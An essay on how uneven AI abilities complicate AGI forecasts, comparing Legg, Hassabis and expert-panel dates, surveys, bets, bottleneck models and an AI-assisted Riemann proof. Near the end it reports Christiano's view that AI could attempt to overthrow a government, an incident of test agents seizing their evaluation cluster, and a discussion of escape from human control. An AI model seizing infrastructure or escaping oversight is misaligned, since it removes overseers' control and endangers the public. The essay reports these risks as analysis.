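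## What unevenness changes in forecasts of AI

A forecast of AGI gives one date to abilities that may arrive years apart. Suppose a forecaster expects AI to automate AI research in 2028, manage year-long projects in 2031 and write songs as moving as a great artist's in 2036. Any of those years could be the forecaster's date for AGI, depending on the definition. Someone who heard only "2036" might think there was plenty of time to prepare for automated research.

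Uneven capabilities make forecasts hard to score even after their deadlines pass. In 2024 Elon Musk predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human within a year. *2025 in AI predictions* rates this "mostly false" but adds that jagged capabilities make it hard to judge. Named milestones like those Toner proposes would be easier to score.

### What the current dates refer to

Three prominent forecasts from 2026 seem to contradict each other. In September, Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, stood by his forecast, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports* (2026). Hassabis gave his in October, as Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'It's Soon'*. The third comes from a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of predicting events), whose answers appear in the Forecasting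 Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

| Forecaster | What has to exist | When |
|---|---|---|
| Legg | "Minimal AGI", which can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do | 50% chance by 2028 |
| Hassabis | A system with the full range of human cognitive abilities | In two to three years, so 2028 or 2029 |
| The panel | A system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | Median 2050 (experts) or 2047 (superforecasters), if it comes before 2100 |

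Legg's milestone is much easier to reach than the panel's. A system that could do what most people do, but was worse than the best tax lawyers at tax law, would pass Legg's test and fail the panel's, so Legg and the panel could both be right. Legg uses "full AGI" for a more demanding milestone, which includes achievements such as new scientific theories and symphonies. He expects it three to six years after minimal AGI, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*.

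The panel's dates, including the median of 2050, assume that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert gave that an 80 per cent chance. The overall chance of such agreement by 2050 is therefore about 40 per cent (half of 80), and it reaches 50 per cent in the late 2050s.

Hassabis's date is so early because he expects AI to improve faster than the panel and Legg do, not because he defines AGI more loosely. His standard includes creativity on the level of Einstein or Mozart, which is at least as demanding as the panel's standard, yet his date is about 20 years sooner. It is also a few years sooner than Legg's rough date for full AGI, the definition closest to his own.

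Hassabis's own forecast has also changed. In January 2026 he expected AGI in five to ten years. By about the end of May he was saying 2030, give or take a year, as Marcus (2026) points out in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*. Marcus sided with the January forecast and predicted no AGI this decade. Hassabis kept the same demanding definition, so a different definition doesn't explain the change. His forecast and the panel's may differ partly because the panel answered in April and May, before the year's major mathematical proofs.

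### How far wording can move a date

A 2023 survey of AI researchers shows how much a question's wording can affect forecasts. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked one group when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance by 2047. They asked another group the same question about every occupation, and the date for a 50 per cent chance was 2116. An occupation is a set of tasks, so machines should be able to do every occupation no later than they can do every task. Most of the 69-year difference must come from how people interpreted the questions.

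Wording could therefore explain the whole gap between 2028 and 2050, though the comparison with Hassabis suggests that it doesn't. Forecasts on narrower questions also depend on wording. The forecasting site Metaculus asked whether an AI song would reach the top 20 before 2027. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander's blog, put the chance between 5 and 80 per cent, depending on whether the question counted songs in which AI only did the singing, drafted the words or supplied a few instrument loops.

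Some forecasters deal with this unevenness by predicting abilities separately. The panel's median expert expected that by 2030 AI would succeed at 80 per cent of software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more, and expected AGI twenty years later. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, has separate forecasts for an AI that can replace a leading company's software engineers, an AI that at least equals top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and superintelligence.

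The project's simplest model for the first of these uses "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, estimates that uplift is now 2, that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, and that replacing the engineers would require an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from mid-2026, that gives spring 2028. All three inputs are rough guesses, and the result depends most on the doubling time. But the prediction is definite, and it doesn't depend on whether the ability to write songs counts toward AGI.

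### Predictions about science and art

Researchers once expected AI to succeed in pop music decades before research mathematics. In a 2016 survey of 352 researchers, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2018), the median forecast was that AI would produce a song good enough for the US Top 40 in about 11 years, or 2027, and would routinely think of and prove theorems fit for top journals in about 43 years, or 2059.

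AI has moved much faster in mathematics than that forecast implied. But the year's major proofs answered questions that people had posed, so AI has not clearly met the whole description. The song forecast looks roughly right, if a little generous. Xania Monet reached a Billboard radio chart in 2025, but the lyrics were by a human poet. The 2023 survey gave a 50 per cent chance that by 2028 AI would produce a song that people could not tell from a popular musician's new work. Neither survey's song question was about how strongly a song moves people, so neither forecast covers the ability most in dispute.

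Forecasts for mathematics were still too slow in 2025 and 2026. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The Riemann hypothesis is one of the seven problems. Spread evenly over 15 years, a 60 per cent chance is about 6 per cent a year, and the proof came within about a year.

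According to Mowshowitz's post, the Metaculus forecast for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was in the 2040s as recently as July 2026 and was 2035 just before the announcement. Many forecasters there don't update their answers, so they probably expected a proof somewhat earlier. The mathematician Terence Tao had suggested "maybe 2050" 35 days before the proof. Another mathematician, Daniel Litt, lost an even-odds bet that nobody would prove the hypothesis by the end of 2026. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills* (2026) describes a different bet, which he had already conceded, about AI writing a paper worthy of a leading journal.

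Not every forecaster underestimated the pace of progress. *2025 in AI predictions* lists a forecaster who gave a 60 per cent chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize Problem in 2025. That prediction was only a year too early.

A bet between Marcus and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, covers science and art in the same list. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* (2024), Marcus and Brundage set out ten tasks:

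| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Understand a new film; understand a new novel; write accurate short biographies and obituaries; master a new video game within hours |
| Experts | Write legal briefs without invented cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code |
| The most able people | Write Pulitzer-standard books; write Oscar-standard screenplays; make Nobel-standard discoveries; translate mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check |

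Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027. Ten entirely separate systems would not count, though developers can adapt a system to a task at reasonable cost. A panel of judges will decide, with about $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work per task as a guide. If Brundage wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity, and if Marcus wins, Brundage gives $20,000. At those odds, Brundage needs to be at least 91 per cent sure of winning to expect to come out ahead. Early forecasts on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17 per cent chance.

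The eight-in-ten rule allows for some jaggedness. Brundage would still win if AI failed at the only two artistic tasks, writing books and screenplays, and did everything else. But the other eight tasks include making a Nobel-standard discovery "with little or no human involvement", and Marcus would win if AI failed at that too.

At the end of 2025, Marcus wrote in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026* that the best system had solved at most four of the tasks, and perhaps none. Results on the tasks must have improved since. AI can now write enormous proofs in Lean, so the translation task looks feasible, although the clarified rules require success on all 20 papers. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are good evidence that AI could do the video game task, but the benchmark's games are much smaller than most commercial ones.

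The discovery task is harder to judge. Alpöge guided the Riemann proof, so it probably had too much human involvement. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis had much less, but the judges would have to decide whether a theorem in computer science is a Nobel-standard scientific discovery. The evidence is weakest for the artistic tasks. Expert readers preferred a fine-tuned model's 450-word passages to human ones, but such passages are far short of a prize-winning book.

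### One weak step in ten

Forecasters who follow average scores can miss sudden changes in what AI can do in practice. Coey treats a job as a chain of steps in which every step has to succeed, so the chance of finishing the job is the product of the chances for each step. Economists call this an O-ring model, after the failed seal that destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. Suppose a job has ten steps, and AI is reliable at nine of them:

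| | Nine strong steps | Weak step | Whole job |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 99% | 50% | 46% |
| After perfecting the strong steps | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| After fixing the weak step instead | 99% | 99% | 90% |

Fixing the weak step raises the average score across the ten steps only from 94 to 99 per cent, but it nearly doubles the success rate. If the same weak step occurs in hundreds of jobs, all of them could become practical at about the same time.

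In One Useful Thing, Mollick expects AI to advance in lurches as developers remove bottlenecks, and he advises people to watch the bottlenecks instead of the benchmarks. He calls such a bottleneck a "reverse salient", a term from the historian Thomas Hughes, who found that the growth of electrical systems often stalled on a single technical or social problem. Mollick's example is slide presentations. AI could already find the material, summarise it and think of a good analogy, but it had to build each slide by writing code, and the results were dull. Once Google's image generator could draw legible text, the company's software could produce each slide as a picture, in almost any style.

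A very small weakness can also block full automation. Mollick describes researchers who used GPT-4.1 to reproduce and update 12 Cochrane reviews, large syntheses of medical studies. The work took two days instead of the usual 12 or so years, and the model was more accurate than human reviewers. But it could not open supplementary files or email scientists for unpublished data. Although these gaps caused less than 1 per cent of the errors, a human expert still had to deal with them.

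Coey's multiplication assumes that a failed step ruins the job. But if a program can detect the failure, AI can try again. A step that works half the time will succeed at least once in seven independent attempts 99 per cent of the time, so it is hardly a bottleneck. Without such a program, AI needs a much higher success rate, so forecasts should state the rate they assume. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would have a 50 per cent chance of completing certain easily checked software tasks that take people years or decades. For a 90 per cent chance, the predicted task length was only hours or days.

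People can also redesign the job around the weak step. Suppose a human worker succeeds at each of the ten steps 90 per cent of the time. Working alone, the human finishes the job 35 per cent of the time and the AI 46 per cent. If the human takes over only the AI's weak step, they finish it 82 per cent of the time. Most of the benefit therefore comes while AI is still far below human level at an essential step.

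The benefit is smaller when a job is hard to divide. A manager who has to hand the whole job to one or the other is left with 46 per cent. Coey expects companies to split messy jobs into separate steps, because those jobs were designed before anyone could hand part of them to AI. Toner similarly thinks that teams of people and AI may remain important for a long time, and that new companies will have an advantage because they have fewer old procedures to change. Forecasts of AI's economic effects therefore have to allow for how fast organisations change as well as how fast models do.

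### Large effects before AGI

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel seems to expect AI to have enormous effects before it meets the panel's definition of AGI. On average, its experts gave a 35 per cent chance that by 2040 AI would matter at least as much as inventions like agriculture. But the median expert's answers imply only about a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2039. The comparison is rough because one figure is an average and the other comes from medians, and because AGI would count as having arrived only if most of the panel agreed that it existed.

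This possibility matters most in AI research, which could speed up progress in everything else. Morris and colleagues point out that engineering slows much of this research, so a model that is excellent at programming could accelerate it even if it had few original ideas. A model that scheduled experiments well and made code run faster would have a similar effect to buying more chips.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that advanced AI could be catastrophic, argues in a comment quoted by Mowshowitz that the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including making better AI. Paul Christiano, who helped to invent the standard method of training chatbots on human preferences, also expects AI to automate AI research as it has automated mathematics, with much faster progress within a year or two. In the lectures introduced in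 *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), he argues that AI systems could try to overthrow a government, and might succeed, as early as 2027. He cites as a warning sign an incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computer cluster running their evaluation.

Marcus doubts that AI's success in mathematics will spread so easily to other fields. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* (Marcus, 2026), he compares the proof to Deep Blue's chess victory, which was amazing but did not generalise to much else. Alpöge and Claude relied on Lean and on more than two million lines of formal mathematics that people had written over several years. Biology and business have nothing comparable. Marcus also takes the need for a brilliant mathematician as a sign that AGI has not arrived.

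Marcus's argument is strong for medicine but weaker for AI research, where software can run the code and score the resulting model. Software cannot easily score the choice of which experiment deserves a month of scarce computing time. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* mentions preliminary results in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts' research taste, though only on tasks with checkable answers. Forecasters also disagree about what automated AI research would lead to. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, surveyed eight experts and ten superforecasters for *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025), which began from the observation that some people expect such automation to transform the economy while others are sceptical.

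Morris and colleagues suggest that a jagged system may be less likely to escape human control than an even one, because it needs people to fill the gaps in its abilities. It may also work alongside employees whom an even system would replace. They think an even system might have little effect on jobs until it became cheaper than people, and then replace them very quickly.

But the people who fill the gaps may have bad intentions. A criminal group could choose a bank to target and launder the money while AI found the flaws in the bank's software. Dependence on humans gives some protection against AI acting alone, but much less against people misusing it. Waiting for the weakest abilities to reach human level is therefore not a cautious policy. As Coey notes, by the time a very uneven system's worst performance matches a person's, its average and best performance will be far above human level.

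### Which weaknesses matter

How much a weakness delays an outcome depends on whether the outcome needs that ability and whether people can supply it instead:

| Outcome | What could hold it back |
|---|---|
| Automated AI research | Poor choice of experiments; failure to notice mistakes |
| Much faster medical progress | Lack of hands-on laboratory skill; the time that trials and approvals take |
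| Replacement of most office workers | Lack of lasting memory; unreliability on long projects; difficulty dealing with colleagues |
| Serious misuse by people | Very little, if the people can do what the AI can't |
| Loss of human control | Poor long-term planning; continued need for human help |

Some of these obstacles lie outside AI itself. Mollick points out that even if AI found promising drugs ten times faster, researchers would still have to recruit patients, treat them and wait for the results. A forecaster who correctly predicts when AI will design a drug could therefore still be wrong by years about when people can buy it.

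The ability to write deeply moving songs is missing from the table because none of these outcomes requires it. A possible exception is an AI or its users gaining power, because an AI that understood how to stir strong feelings with a song might also be better at manipulating people. But propaganda can work without being great art, and researchers can test directly whether an AI changes people's minds. Songwriting ability still matters a great deal to musicians' jobs, and to anyone who wants to know whether AI can do everything people can.
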